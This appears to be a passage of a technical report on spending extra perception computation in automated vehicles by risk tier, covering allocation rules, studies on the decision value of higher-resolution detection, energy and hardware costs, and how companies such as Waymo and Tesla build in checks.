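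In simulations by Wasif and colleagues, cross-checking different signals helped protect cars against attacks that tampered with steering and acceleration commands or created false lidar obstacles. With cross-checking, attacks on the commands caused a crash or made the car leave the road in 34% of attacked drives, compared with 65% for the strongest competing system. For false obstacles, the figures were 11% and 20%. The simulations did not include an attacker who knew the score's threshold and tried to stay below it.

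## How should limited computation be divided between easy and dangerous moments?

A developer should add a version in a situation as long as the harm it is expected to prevent there outweighs the computation it uses. In the example below, running three versions only at junctions uses a tenth of the extra computation of running three everywhere, and achieves half the reduction in missed hazards. The car's computer must still be able to run all three at once, so tiering saves energy and frees capacity but hardly lowers the cost of hardware.

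### When is another version worth running?

The rule compares two amounts for one hour spent in a given situation, such as driving through junctions. A developer who already runs *n* versions there should add another if

*h* × *e* × *s* × [*M*(*n*) − *M*(*n* + 1)] > *λ* × *c*

The left side is the expected harm that the extra version prevents in that hour. As before, *h* is the number of hazards per hour, *e* the chance that the car fails to recover after a miss, and *s* the harm from a collision. *M*(*n*) is the chance that *n* versions miss a hazard under their voting rule.

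On the right side, *c* is the computation one version uses per hour, and *λ* (lambda) is the value of one unit of computation, in the same units as the harm. If the extra version raises false alarms, the developer has to subtract the harm they cause from the left side.

The rule follows from a fixed budget. Suppose the car can use an amount of computation *B* in a typical day and spends *t* hours in each situation. The developer wants to choose the number of versions for each situation so as to

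minimise Σ *t* × *h* × *e* × *s* × *M*(*n*), while keeping Σ *t* × *n* × *c* ≤ *B*

where Σ means the sum over all situations. If a unit of computation would prevent more harm at junctions than it prevents on country roads, moving it to junctions reduces the total harm. The plan is as good as it can be when no such move remains. Every version that runs then prevents at least *λ* of harm per unit of computation, and every version left out would prevent less. The budget therefore determines *λ*, and a smaller budget makes it higher.

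The time *t* appears in both sums and cancels out, so a rare situation ranks as high as a common one with the same harm per hour, but it uses less of the budget.

A developer can list every possible addition, rank them by harm prevented per unit of computation, and work down the list until the available computation runs out. This works if each further version helps less than the one before, which is not always true. In the earlier voting example, going from one version to two that must agree raises the chance of a miss from 1% to 1.89%. Adding a third version and using a majority vote then lowers it to 0.124%. A developer who tested one addition at a time would stop at a single version. The correct comparison is between one version and three, with the benefit divided by the computation that the two added versions use.

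### Twenty hazards in an hour

Suppose a car meets 20 hazards in an hour of driving, ten during the six minutes it spends at junctions and ten during the other 54. A single model misses 1% of them, and three models with a majority vote miss 0.124%, the figure calculated earlier for models that share a tenth of their misses. A "model-minute" is one model running for one minute.

| | One version everywhere | Three at junctions, one elsewhere | Three everywhere |
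|---|---|---|---|
| Extra model-minutes per hour | 0 | 12 | 120 |
| Misses at junctions, per 1,000 hours | 100 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Misses elsewhere, per 1,000 hours | 100 | 100 | 12.4 |
| All misses, per 1,000 hours | 200 | 112.4 | 24.8 |

Preventing one miss takes about 137 model-minutes at junctions. On other roads it takes about 1,230, because hazards occur one-ninth as often. If a miss does equal harm in both places, extra versions are therefore best used at junctions first. Even if the versions were much less independent at junctions, with half of each version's misses shared, the extra versions would still prevent about five times as many misses per model-minute there as on other roads.

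About 89% of the remaining misses occur in the lower tier. Even perfect detection at junctions would prevent only another 12 misses in 1,000 hours, while a better single model that halved the misses elsewhere would prevent 50. A developer with a tiered scheme should therefore put most further work into the model that runs alone in the lower tier.

Sorting the lower tier more finely also helps. Suppose half of the ten hazards away from junctions occur in six minutes on dark streets with parked cars. Adding those minutes to the upper tier raises the extra computation to 24 model-minutes, a fifth of the extra computation required to run three versions everywhere, and achieves three quarters of the maximum reduction in misses.

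The voting rule also changes where extra computation prevents the most misses. If any one version can raise the alarm, two versions miss 0.108% of hazards and three miss 0.100%, so the third makes almost no difference. A second version on quiet roads then prevents about 12 times as many misses per model-minute as a third version at junctions. Running two versions everywhere under this rule would leave 21.6 misses per 1,000 hours, fewer than running three everywhere with a majority vote, and would use half the extra computation. It would also cause more false alarms, which the developer has to include when estimating harm.

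### What if the trigger fails at one junction in twenty?

If the trigger fails at 5% of junctions, the car drives through those junctions with only one version running. Misses at junctions then rise from 12.4 to 16.8 per 1,000 hours, an increase of about a third. Total misses rise only 4%, from 112.4 to 116.8, because most misses occur in the lower tier.

This assumes that the trigger fails at ordinary junctions. It may instead fail where the danger is greatest, such as at a new junction that is missing from the map and unfamiliar to drivers. If the 5% of junctions where it fails contain 20% of the junction hazards, misses at junctions rise to 29.9 per 1,000 hours, more than double the original figure. A developer should therefore measure the share of hazards that the trigger misses, as well as the share of junctions.

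### Should every tier have a minimum?

The rule allocates computation wherever it prevents the most harm, which can leave a quiet residential street with very little protection. It also relies on estimates of how many hazards each situation contains, and those estimates are least reliable for rare situations.

In *Situation-Aware Environment Perception Using a Multi-Layer Attention Map*, Henning, Müller and colleagues (2022) instead describe a system that sets a minimum level of performance for each region around the vehicle. The minimum is higher where, for example, the planned path crosses an area in which the system expects traffic. The system then selects the set of perception modules that meets every minimum with the least computation. On real driving data, this reduced total processing time by 59%.

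A minimum protects every region, but the method does not show how high it should be or whether exceeding it would be worthwhile. The method also adds up the performance of the modules in a region, which overstates the benefit of a second detector that fails on the same inputs as the first. Henning and colleagues took the performance values in their tests from expert judgement. A developer could combine both approaches by first setting the highest acceptable miss rate for every tier, then assigning the remaining computation where it prevents the most harm. If one version exceeds the acceptable miss rate on quiet roads, the lower tier needs a better version or a second one, even if the extra computation would prevent more harm elsewhere.

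### What has adaptive perception saved?

The research systems that report savings vary model size, frame rate, or the region or level of detail they process, but not the number of versions. Their savings are therefore only a rough guide to what tiering could save.

Adaptive N-version programming varies the number of software versions it runs. *On the Constituent Attributes of Software and Organisational Resilience* (2018) describes this method for conventional software and notes that its operating cost still lacked a thorough analysis. The method ranks the available versions by how often they agree with the majority and runs only the highest-ranked ones. In a car, this could exclude the most useful version, such as a lidar detector that sees a person whom several camera detectors miss.

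Xia and colleagues' system, which cut perception energy by a factor of 1.9 to 3.5, uses four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, it runs a camera-only model on one frame in six, or once every 0.3 seconds, and predicts how other vehicles move in between. A car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in that time. At the hardest level, it runs an ensemble version of a larger camera-and-lidar model on every frame.

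The researchers estimated this energy by counting the operations each model performs and dividing by the efficiency of a desktop graphics card. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) recommends measuring energy per frame, or steady power use, on automotive hardware instead. An operation count leaves out the power a computer uses while idle and the power used by sensors, which can exceed that of the models.

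Xia and colleagues' levels also reflect how hard an image is for a detector, not how much harm a mistake would do. A sunny street beside a school could fall into the easiest level. More computation of the same kind was not enough for the hardest quarter of scenes, where even the largest setting reached an accuracy score of 0.72, below the 0.74 that the researchers required.

Henning, Buchholz and Dietmayer (2022), in *Situation-Aware Environment Perception for Decentralized Automation Architectures*, studied a planned driverless shuttle with an identical sensor module at each of its four corners, each with its own cameras, radars, lidar and computer. Because the shuttle did not exist yet, they measured one module's power use in a laboratory and simulated a 7.5-kilometre route in Germany. For most of the route, only one of the two front modules was active. They estimated that this would cut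 perception energy by 31.9% per trip and by 36.2% over a ten-hour day, which included five-minute stops with all modules on standby.

In these measurements, the savings came from putting a module on standby, which cut its power use by about 44%. Keeping the module on but processing fewer regions increased its power use by about 2.3%, because the neural networks expected a fixed amount of input and the software had to fill in the missing part. A tiered scheme could have the same problem if it leaves a computer running and only slightly reduces its workload.

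Part of the 36.2% also comes from giving up redundancy. Both front modules cover the road ahead, and the scheme switches one of them off. Henning and colleagues assumed that the output of any single module can be trusted, an assumption that redundancy is meant to avoid. A follow-up, *The Impact of Frame-Dropping on Performance and Energy Consumption for Multi-Object Tracking* (2023), suggests running an accurate lidar detector on half of the data by default and on more of it in critical situations, which would use more power.

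### Spare time is not the same as low risk

Some systems decide how much to compute based on how busy the computer is. *SlackDrive* (Pei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a controller that changes how many visual tokens, or pieces of image information, a driving model processes at each step. The controller divides the time the last step took by the time that step would normally take, and keeps a running average and spread of this ratio. It then chooses the setting with the best expected driving score that should still finish before the deadline.

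With a limit of 180 milliseconds per step, the controller scored 83.3 out of 100, compared with 81.1 for the best fixed setting. It used less than half the computation of the full model, which never finished within that limit. With a limit of 340 milliseconds, the controller scored 87.8, compared with 86.2 for the best alternative. Late answers counted as zero.

This is a sensible way to meet a deadline, but it ignores risk. An empty road and a crowded crossing get the same amount of computation if the computer is equally busy. The driving model could even get less at a crowded crossing if the scene increases the load from other software on the same computer. A tiered scheme could use such a controller within a tier, as long as the controller cannot reduce computation below the tier's minimum.

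Pei and colleagues also ran three fixed settings on 10,439 test scenes, which show how quickly the benefit of extra computation can shrink:

| Setting | Normal time per step | Average driving score |
|---|---|---|
| 135 tokens | 54 ms | 62.9 |
| 432 tokens | 84 ms | 81.2 |
| All tokens | 226 ms | 88.5 |

The smallest setting alone caused a collision in 1,133 scenes, while the middle setting alone did so in 74. The first 30 extra milliseconds therefore prevented a net 1,059 collisions, while the next 142 prevented only 326, about a fifteenth as many per millisecond. Under the allocation rule, a developer should use at least the middle setting everywhere before using the largest anywhere, unless a trigger can identify the scenes where the largest helps.

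*AdaThinkDrive* (2025) describes a driving model that reasons at length mainly in difficult scenes. The model took 14% less time than one that always reasoned at length, and scored 1.4 points higher.

The system in *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to using computation where it prevents harm. It first examines the whole image at low resolution and chooses an action, such as keeping the current speed. It then places imaginary objects at different points on the road and checks whether each would change that action. It runs high-resolution detection only on areas where an unseen object would change the action and on detected objects that the action depends on. The system repeats these steps until no new area needs checking. It chose the same action as full high-resolution detection in about 98% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels.

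A tiered scheme could apply this method to its extra versions. Two more detectors that each examined a quarter of the image would together need roughly half the computation of one that examined all of it. The test by Pham Cong and colleagues does not show how well this would work, because it treats the high-resolution detector as correct. Matching that detector's action would count as a success even if it had overlooked a pedestrian.

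### Does a lower average mean a smaller computer?

In the example with 20 hazards, the tiered car runs 1.2 versions on average but still needs processors, memory and a power supply for three. Two recent studies of redundancy in automated vehicles suggest that it is hard to reduce the hardware by lowering the average, although neither study varies redundancy with risk.

*Resilience through Automated Adaptive Configuration for Distribution and Replication* (Stoller, Jayasankar and Liu, 2025) presents a method for rearranging software after a computer crashes. Suppose a vehicle has three computers and must keep a program running even if two fail. Without rearrangement, all three must run a copy. If the system can start a new copy after each failure, two running copies are enough at first, which saves a third of the computation. The vehicle still needs all three computers.

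The method was applied to a model of an open-source driving system. In one case, the vehicle had two computers with four processor cores each. Perception needed two cores, and the other four programs needed one each. Only perception ran as two copies, because a crash would otherwise erase its record of moving objects, so the software used all eight cores. After one computer failed, the programs still needed six cores but only four remained. Rearranging the software worked only because planning and control could move to a laptop with spare capacity.

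The study used identical copies to guard against crashes and excluded software faults. A developer of a tiered scheme faces the same limit. In addition, if a computer fails just before a junction, the remaining ones may be unable to run the upper tier, so the developer must either provide enough capacity for that case or make the car slow down or stop.

In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) looked for hardware that could be removed from a Level 4 vehicle, which drives itself within its operational design domain without relying on a human to take over. Their model vehicle had 18 parts, including eight sensors and two computers. They considered cost only for designs that met every safety requirement, including after a fault.

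The rear camera was the only part the researchers could remove outright, and they could not remove any two parts together. Even removing the camera required a stricter policy, under which the vehicle stops safely after certain sensor failures instead of driving on. Neither computer could be removed, although the computers had the highest assumed hardware cost of any part. Merging the rear lidar's functions into the front lidar gave the best result, cutting the vehicle's lifetime cost by 5.55%. When the researchers varied their cost assumptions 5,000 times, the saving was always positive but sometimes below 1%, partly because a merged sensor needs upgrades and new safety tests.

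Ferreira and Fallahi invented the inputs to demonstrate their method, so 5.55% is not a forecast for a real vehicle. The change is also permanent, whereas a tiered scheme switches versions on and off during a drive. Removing hardware saves little even in a model built to find savings, so designers of a scheme that keeps all of its hardware should not expect cheaper parts.

### What are the savings worth?

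Energy savings depend on how much power the computer uses when idle. Peltonen (2026), in *From Smarter to Hungrier*, measured a vehicle-scale computer at 30.6 watts when idle and 35.3 watts at 40% processor load. The load was reading and storing sensor data, and running neural networks would use more power. The computer and its sensors together used 108 watts. Two thirds of that went to the sensors, which a tiered scheme would usually leave on.

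Larger systems can save more power. Peltonen cites industry reports of 70 to 150 watts for Tesla's driving computers and estimates of 800 to 1,000 watts for robotaxis. Peltonen calculates that an extra 1,000 watts would raise an electric car's energy use by about 5%, which is roughly right at motorway speed. At an average of 30 km/h in a city, the same 1,000 watts would add about 20%, because the car needs more than three hours to cover 100 km.

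To see what tiering might save, suppose the computer uses 100 watts when idle and another 100 watts for each version it runs.

| | Average versions | Average power | Peak power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version everywhere | 1 | 200 W | 200 W |
| Three at junctions, one elsewhere | 1.2 | 220 W | 400 W |
| Three everywhere | 3 | 400 W | 400 W |

Tiering saves 180 watts compared with running three versions everywhere. For a car that uses 15 to 20 kWh per 100 km, this is 3% to 4% of its energy use at 30 km/h. A robotaxi that drives 4,000 hours a year would save 720 kWh, worth $144 at 20 cents per kWh.

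By the same figures, preventing one miss on roads away from junctions takes about 20 hours of running a version, or about 40 cents of electricity. Real misses are probably much rarer than in this example. If they were a thousand times rarer, the cost would be about $400 per miss prevented, which could still be low if many of the misses would injure someone. When electricity is the only cost, the allocation rule will therefore often favour running all the versions everywhere.

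Tiering is easier to justify when computation is scarce for another reason, such as heat. The cooling system may be able to handle three versions for a minute but not for an hour, although a robotaxi working at night in a city might need the upper tier for an hour. Tiering also frees capacity on quiet roads for other tasks, which should be ones that can stop at once, such as compressing recordings or preparing map updates. A task needed for safe driving should not rely on this capacity, because the extra versions will need it when the car reaches a junction.

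## Does spending more on perception lead to better driving decisions?

Using more compute for perception does not reliably improve driving decisions. In tests on recorded drives, running an object detector at a higher resolution made 34% to 62% of the affected driving decisions worse, depending on the data and the driving software. The total effect ranged from a large improvement to none. Most of this evidence comes from *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham and Ho, 2026), which compared two resolutions of the same detector. It did not add independent versions or a vote, so its results are only indirect evidence about tiered redundancy.

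### What is decision value?

The *decision value* of extra computation is the fall in a driving decision's loss when a costlier perception output replaces a cheap one. The loss is a number that measures how bad the decision is, given what was really on the road. For one camera frame,

*V* = *L*(cheap) − *L*(costly)

where *L*(cheap) is the loss of the decision based on the cheap output and *L*(costly) the loss of the decision based on the costlier one. *V* is positive if the extra computation improves the decision, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the decision worse.

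Pham and Ho's main test uses a simple braking controller. It considers objects up to 80 metres ahead in a corridor 2.4 metres wide and calculates how hard the car must brake to stop two metres behind the most urgent one. It then keeps its speed, slows at 2.5 m/s² or brakes hard at 6 m/s². The loss compares this command with the braking that the labelled scene requires:

*L* = (shortfall)² + 0.12 × (excess)² + 0.02 × (change from the previous command)

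A shortfall of 8 m/s² or more adds another 6.

In one frame, the detector missed a bus at low resolution and found it at high resolution. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software placed it inside, so the car braked hard unnecessarily. The excess braking of 6 m/s² gives a loss of 0.12 × 36 + 0.02 × 6 = 4.44, while the low-resolution output gives a loss of zero. The decision value is therefore −4.44, even though the detector found a real bus. In another frame, the bus missed at low resolution was in the car's path, and finding it at high resolution made the car slow down as it should.

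This loss is much higher for braking too little than for braking too much. If the scene requires braking at 6 m/s² and the car does not brake, the loss is 36, about eight times the loss from the needless hard stop.

### Recorded drives and an ideal allocator

Pham and Ho built a benchmark called Decision Evaluation for Escalated Perception (DEEP). In most of its tests, the lower-compute output comes from the YOLOv8s detector on images 320 pixels wide, and the higher-compute output from the same detector at 640 pixels. The images come from KITTI, nuScenes, nuPlan and NAVSIM, four public driving datasets.

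Besides the braking controller, the researchers tested a controller that chooses both braking and sideways movement over the next three seconds. They also tested two published planners, PDM-Closed and IDM, and a learned planner, which they scored by how far its path was from the one the recording car took.

The reference is an ideal allocator with access to the decision value of every frame. It escalates the frames with the highest positive values until it reaches its budget, so it never escalates a frame where the extra computation does harm. No real car could do this, because calculating the decision value requires both outputs and the true scene. But the ideal allocator shows how much a perfect trigger could gain. Escalating every frame would not show this upper limit, because some escalations do harm.

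### How often did the extra computation help?

The table shows results for escalating from 320 to 640 pixels. The last two columns give the share of total loss that escalation removed, compared with processing every frame at 320 pixels.

| Data and driving software | Frames whose loss changed | Share of these made worse | Escalating every frame | Ideal allocator, at most 20% of frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
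| KITTI, braking | 2,075 of 8,008 | 34% | 51.7% | 62.1% |
| KITTI, braking and sideways movement | 678 of 8,008 | 48% | 12.8% | 17.8% |
| nuScenes, 85 scenes, braking | 273 of 3,376 | 40% | 16.5% | 27.8% |
| nuScenes, all 850 scenes, braking | 2,893 of 34,149 | 47% | 1.1% | 31.4% |
| nuScenes, 85 scenes, learned planner | 1,612 of 2,655 | 49% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| nuPlan, PDM-Closed | 45 of 1,440 | 44% | 9.8% | 14.7% |

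On all 850 nuScenes scenes, the higher resolution improved 1,535 braking decisions and worsened 1,358. Escalating every frame had no reliable effect on the total loss, with a 95% interval from an 18.3% increase to a 17.4% reduction. The ideal allocator removed 31.4% of the loss by escalating only the 4.5% of frames where escalation helped, although its budget allowed a fifth.

The result for escalating every frame depends largely on a few night scenes. The eight scenes with the largest effects were all recorded at night, and seven came from two recordings. Without the five most harmful and five most helpful scenes, escalating every frame reduced the loss by 7.7% (interval 4.6% to 10.7%).

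The result also depends on a questionable assumption in the loss, which treats every object in the corridor as something to stop behind, even a car moving at the same speed. In most frames where the loss required strong braking, the object was moving, and the recording car usually did not slow down much. When Pham and Ho instead assumed that the vehicle ahead could brake at 4 m/s², escalating every frame reduced the loss by 7.0%, with an interval of 2.8% to 11.1%. As before, 47% of the affected decisions got worse. Higher resolution therefore probably helps a little overall on these roads, but harmful changes cancel most of the possible gain.

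The share of worsened decisions can also be misleading because it counts a slight, unnecessary slowdown the same as a failure to brake. On KITTI, about a third of the affected braking decisions got worse, but the total harm was only 17% of the total benefit. The highest share, 62%, comes from PDM-Closed on NAVSIM. Of the 1,004 decisions affected there, 975 changed how far the car progressed along its route. Only 110 changed the score for collisions in which the car was at fault, and 43% of those got worse.

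### Why can a better detector lead to a worse decision?

At a higher resolution, the detector finds more real objects but also reports more that do not exist. Pham and Ho examined braking decisions on the 85 nuScenes scenes, using true positions for objects that the detector had correctly found. Among the frames where the decision got worse at the higher resolution, the controller reacted to a new false detection in 76%, and the detector had recovered an object that required braking in only 6%. Among the frames where the decision improved, these figures were 29% and 62%.

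The software can also misplace objects, like the bus in the example, because it estimates distance from a single camera image. Correcting the positions of matched objects nearly eliminated the harm to the controller that also moves sideways, with total harm falling below 6% of total benefit in four of five detector settings. The braking controller still made worse decisions in 25% to 48% of affected frames, so better distance estimates alone would not solve the problem.

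The same change in detections can help one driving program and harm another. The higher resolution affected both the braking controller and the learned planner on 79 nuScenes frames, and on 40 of those it helped one and harmed the other. A developer therefore has to measure the value of extra perception with the planner the car will use.

In theory, more information cannot hurt on average if the decision-maker combines it perfectly with what it already has. Here, however, the output that takes more computation replaces the one that takes less, and a fixed rule acts on it. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) gives a theoretical driving example of the same problem. A driver who changes lanes based on what is visible, ignoring how it relates to what is hidden, can run a greater risk than one who follows a cautious default.

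### Sending hard images to a stronger detector

*Detector routing* sends some images to a fast, weak detector and others to a slower, more accurate one. *Adaptive Feeding* (2017), a paper on this method, found that the fast detector did at least as well as the slower one on about 80% of images.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Edge Offloading Decisions for Object Detection*, calculated how much replacing the weak detector's output with the strong one's on a single image would change accuracy over a set of images. The change was zero or negative for 19% of images in one dataset and 28% in another. A router given these exact values was more accurate than the strong detector alone. The practical router used only the weak detector's output and could not identify which images should not go to the strong one.

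In *Budget-Adaptive Routing*, Geng, Mohan and Ott (2026) trained a small network to choose between a weak and a strong detector based on the image, before either detector runs. The strong detector did better than the weak one on 25.1% of images, worse on 12.3% and equally well on the rest, so it was the worse choice on about a third of the images where the choice mattered. The best router reached an accuracy score of 0.808, compared with 0.791 for the strong detector and 0.760 for the weak one.

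These routers are designed to improve detection, but better detection does not reliably lead to better driving. Pham and Ho compared four measures of detection improvement with decision value. Among frames where a measure and decision value were both non-zero, they had opposite signs on 25% to 33% of braking frames and on about half of the learned planner's frames.

Measures that take the planner into account were not a reliable guide either. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) scores detections by their influence on a planner, and *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) examines how perception errors affect a planner that maximises expected utility. Pham and Ho used each measure, with full hindsight, to choose a fifth of the frames for the braking controller. The measures captured 24% and 17% of the ideal allocator's gain, respectively, compared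 with 12% for a random choice. A detection measure that weights errors by risk captured 57.5%, but only 22.7% when the software had to estimate every object's position from the camera image.

### Can a car pick the right frames?

A practical allocator has to choose which frames get the heavier perception mode before that mode runs. Pham and Ho tested several, including a "gate", a model made of many small decision trees that predicts decision value from 65 features of the lighter mode's output. On 228 nuScenes test scenes, with the heavier mode limited to a fifth of the frames, the gate removed 12.7% of the braking loss (interval 2.1% to 30.0%), while the ideal allocator removed 27.9%. When they trained the same gate on measures of detection improvement instead, its results ranged from a 3.3% increase in braking loss to a 0.8% reduction.

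A single scene supplied 59% of the gate's gain. The gate also ranked all the frames after the drives were over, whereas a car has to decide whether to escalate each frame as it arrives. When the gate used a threshold set in advance and a running limit on escalations, the gain fell to 6.0%.

The gate's running time was a larger problem. On the small computer used for the main benchmark, the slower mode took 19.35 milliseconds per frame. A budget of 20% of that time allowed 3.87 milliseconds, and the gate used 3.54 of them. The remaining 0.33 milliseconds per frame were enough to escalate only 1.7% of frames, and the gate no longer beat a random choice. A simpler gate, using only features that described how urgent the detected objects seemed, took 1.63 milliseconds in a later test. It removed 9.1% of the loss on the 228 scenes, but the interval extended to zero, and the gain fell to 4.7% when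 the gate had to decide as frames arrived.

Learned gates also worked only in familiar cities. In a separate test, a learned gate beat a random choice by 7.0 percentage points on recordings it had not seen in training. But no learned gate trained in Boston beat a random choice in Singapore, or the reverse. Developers should therefore retest a learned gate before the cars enter a new city.

Among simpler triggers, the car's speed worked well on KITTI, where escalating the fastest fifth of frames captured 42% of the ideal gain for braking, compared with 8% for a random choice. On nuScenes, speed did not clearly beat a random choice. With a fifth of frames escalated, the uncertainty of the low-compute detections did not beat a random choice in any of the ten main settings, which is further reason not to rely on that signal alone. Pham and Ho did not test a map trigger, which would use very little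 computing time.

### Do better detectors still improve driving?

Better perception does lead to better driving on average. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 lidar detectors in the same driving system in the CARLA simulator. The system drove better and had fewer collisions when its detector had higher average precision, a standard accuracy measure. The absolute correlations were 0.81 with the driving score and 0.90 with the number of collisions. Measures based on changes in the planned path had weaker correlations, from 0.65 to 0.78.

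*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) passed improved detections to two planners, PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner, in a closed-loop test. PDM-Closed succeeded more often with all three detectors tested, mainly because of fewer collisions. Diffusion Planner improved with only two. Even with perfect information about objects, Diffusion Planner succeeded in 56.8% of cases, compared with 89.7% for PDM-Closed, so its own planning was the main limit.

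These results can occur even when swaps often do harm on single frames. When Pham and Ho replaced YOLOv8s with three clearly better detectors, the braking loss fell by 31% to 37%, although 41% to 44% of the affected decisions got worse, because the benefits were much larger than the harms. Of two swaps between detectors that found nearly the same share of real objects, one reduced the loss by 4.9% and the other increased it by 9.3%. A model being different is therefore not enough reason to swap it in, but a better model can be well worth the extra resources.

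Higher resolution eventually adds little. Pham Cong and colleagues, including both researchers from the decision-value study, scored braking on three datasets with a measure that accounts for missed and needless braking. The score rose from 52.7 at 320 pixels to 61.4 at 640, but only to 61.6 at the cameras' full resolution, which has about eight times as many pixels as the 640-pixel images.

They also tested their method of checking selected areas in CARLA, on 155 routes that require braking. With this method, the car braked hard unnecessarily 3.07 times per run, compared with 3.97 when the detector processed the whole image at the higher resolution. It also missed slightly fewer of the situations that required braking, but this difference could be due to chance. Choosing where to look can therefore reduce false alarms as well as computation, at least with this controller.

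It is unclear whether the value of a single decision predicts what happens next on the road. Pham and Ho simulated drives in nuPlan with replayed detections, used the more resource-intensive mode for one step, and compared the following eight seconds with a run that used only the lighter mode. The single step changed PDM-Closed's safety loss in 70 cases. The direction of the change matched the single-step result in 57.1% of them, with an interval of 40.5% to 73.2%, so the match may be no better than chance. In CARLA, using the more intensive mode for one frame changed the loss over eight seconds by a median of 83, but two runs with identical settings also differed by 63.

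### What would a test with added versions look like?

An added version supplements the first version's output instead of replacing it, so its decision value depends on the voting rule:

*V* = *L*(first version alone) − *L*(vote of all versions)

The table applies Pham and Ho's braking loss to invented cases. Each real hazard requires braking at 6 m/s², and the car was not already braking.

| What the three versions detect | Any one of three | Two of three |
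|---|---|---|
| Real hazard: the first version misses it, both others find it | +35.88 | +35.88 |
| Real hazard: only one of the added versions finds it | +35.88 | 0 |
| Real hazard: only the first version finds it | 0 | −35.88 |
| No hazard: one added version reports one | −4.44 | 0 |
| No hazard: only the first version reports one | 0 | +4.44 |

Under "any one of three", extra versions can only add objects to the list. This controller responds to the most urgent object, so if the first version's position estimates stay unchanged, the car will brake at least as hard as before, and the only possible harm is needless braking. With these weights, the extra versions are worthwhile if they prevent at least one such miss for every eight needless hard stops they cause.

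Researchers could run this test on existing recordings. They would save the output of three different detectors for every frame, apply each voting rule, and pass the result to the same planner. They should compare at least five setups:

- one version throughout;
- three versions throughout;
- three versions only in the upper tier, with the trigger based on the map, speed and darkness;
- three versions on the same number of frames, chosen at random;
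- one better detector that uses as much computation as the tiered scheme.

A comparison with random choice would show whether the trigger adds anything. A comparison with a better detector is also necessary because upgrades alone reduced the braking loss by about a third.

The researchers should report braking too little and braking too much separately for each tier, and include the trigger's running time in the total computing time. They should also keep at least one city out of all training and tuning. They would need many more night recordings than nuScenes contains, because even with its 34,149 frames, the interval for the effect of escalating every frame was about 36 percentage points wide.

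A closed-loop test should follow, with many runs of each route. The extra versions should stay on for the whole approach to a junction or other dangerous stretch, as they would in a tiered car, because normal variation between runs can hide the effect of using them on a single frame.

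## Do today's automated vehicles add checks when the risk rises?

Some automated vehicles get an extra check in unclear situations, but the documented checks come from people at remote centres. None of the documents discussed below, from Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, NVIDIA, Aurora and May Mobility, describes a vehicle that runs more independent models as the risk rises. This is only weak evidence that no such vehicle exists, because companies keep much of their design confidential.

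### What runs all the time in a Waymo car?

The fast perception component described earlier feeds a decoder, which predicts how other road users will move and proposes a path. The separate validation layer, also AI-based, then checks every proposed path. Waymo calls this layer a hard backstop. *Waymo's Backup Systems*, an undated overview from Let's Talk Self-Driving, also describes independent collision avoidance systems that constantly scan the road. Fox News reports that the newest Waymo computer has two units that can both run the full workload during normal driving, so one can take over if the other fails.

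| Check | When it runs | What it guards against | How a conflict ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation layer | On every proposed path | Unsafe plans | The layer blocks the path |
| Second computer | Alongside the first | Computer faults | The healthy computer takes over |
| Slow vision-language model | Not stated | Misreading an unusual scene | The decoder combines both inputs |
| Remote adviser | When the car sends a request | Unclear situations | The car accepts or rejects the advice |

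The validation layer may be only partly independent. According to Waymo, the decoder that proposes the path also produces signals for validating it, and the system's explicit list of objects helps make validation possible. The layer can therefore reject a path that runs through a pedestrian on the list. If perception missed the pedestrian, the layer could approve the path unless it has a separate way to detect objects. Waymo's two descriptions of the layer don't mention one. The second computer isn't an independent check either if it runs copies of the same models.

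Checking every path also does not help when the system fails to recognise what makes a path unsafe. Hatlestad (2026), a climate campaigner, writes in the opinion piece *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a Californian freeway. The state barred the company from its freeways in November 2026.

Waymo has been reducing the number of models in its cars. The industry once used separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and notice when a light changes, and Waymo argues that such a collection becomes impossible to maintain at scale. Those models did different jobs, so they did not provide redundancy. But each model added for redundancy would also need training, testing and updating, and running it for only a few minutes an hour would not reduce that work.

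### Does the slow model check the fast one?

Waymo's slower model, trained using Google's Gemini, is more like extra processing within one system than an independent check on the faster component. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that the two share a decoder, and that training adjusts both based on the decoder's errors. They therefore learn to contribute to one decision rather than to assess the road independently.

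The two components have different strengths, so each may pick up something the other misses. But the decoder has learned how much weight to give each input, so Waymo has to measure the rate of missed hazards for the whole system rather than calculate it from the two components' separate rates, as it could with a simple vote.

The slow model's response time also limits what it can catch. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control and poor at judging positions, so the slow model provides "hints" instead. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-CEO, gave Understanding AI the example of an object that appears from behind a parked car, when milliseconds matter. Only the fast component can react in time. The slow model suits situations that last longer, such as a police officer directing traffic around a crash.

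Waymo doesn't say whether the slow model runs continuously or only in complicated scenes. Even if it ran only in complicated scenes, the system would be escalating to a slower model without getting an independent vote.

### What do other companies describe?

Tesla replaced its separate modules with a single end-to-end network. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that separate modules were much easier to debug, but that engineers found it very hard to write human values into code, according to Understanding AI. The two chips in Tesla's computer, described earlier, guard against hardware faults. Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details of how it works.

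NVIDIA supplies computers and software to carmakers. Its safety report describes diverse and redundant computers, sensors and software, with more of them for higher levels of automation. A robotaxi would therefore have more redundancy than a car with driver assistance, but the amount in each vehicle stays the same whether it is on an empty road or at a busy junction. NVIDIA is also exploring models that predict which perception failures could be dangerous and should lead to fail-safe behaviour. A tiered scheme could use such a prediction to trigger extra checks.

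Mobileye's two independent channels, also described earlier, are closer to real versions, but running both all the time would be fixed redundancy.

A company could run extra models at junctions without telling the public, so a lack of public information about tiers doesn't show that nobody uses them. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Their replies, such as *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), cover that subject, not the number of models on board. Waymo also withheld internal manuals and specific system boundaries as confidential.

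### Asking a person for a second opinion

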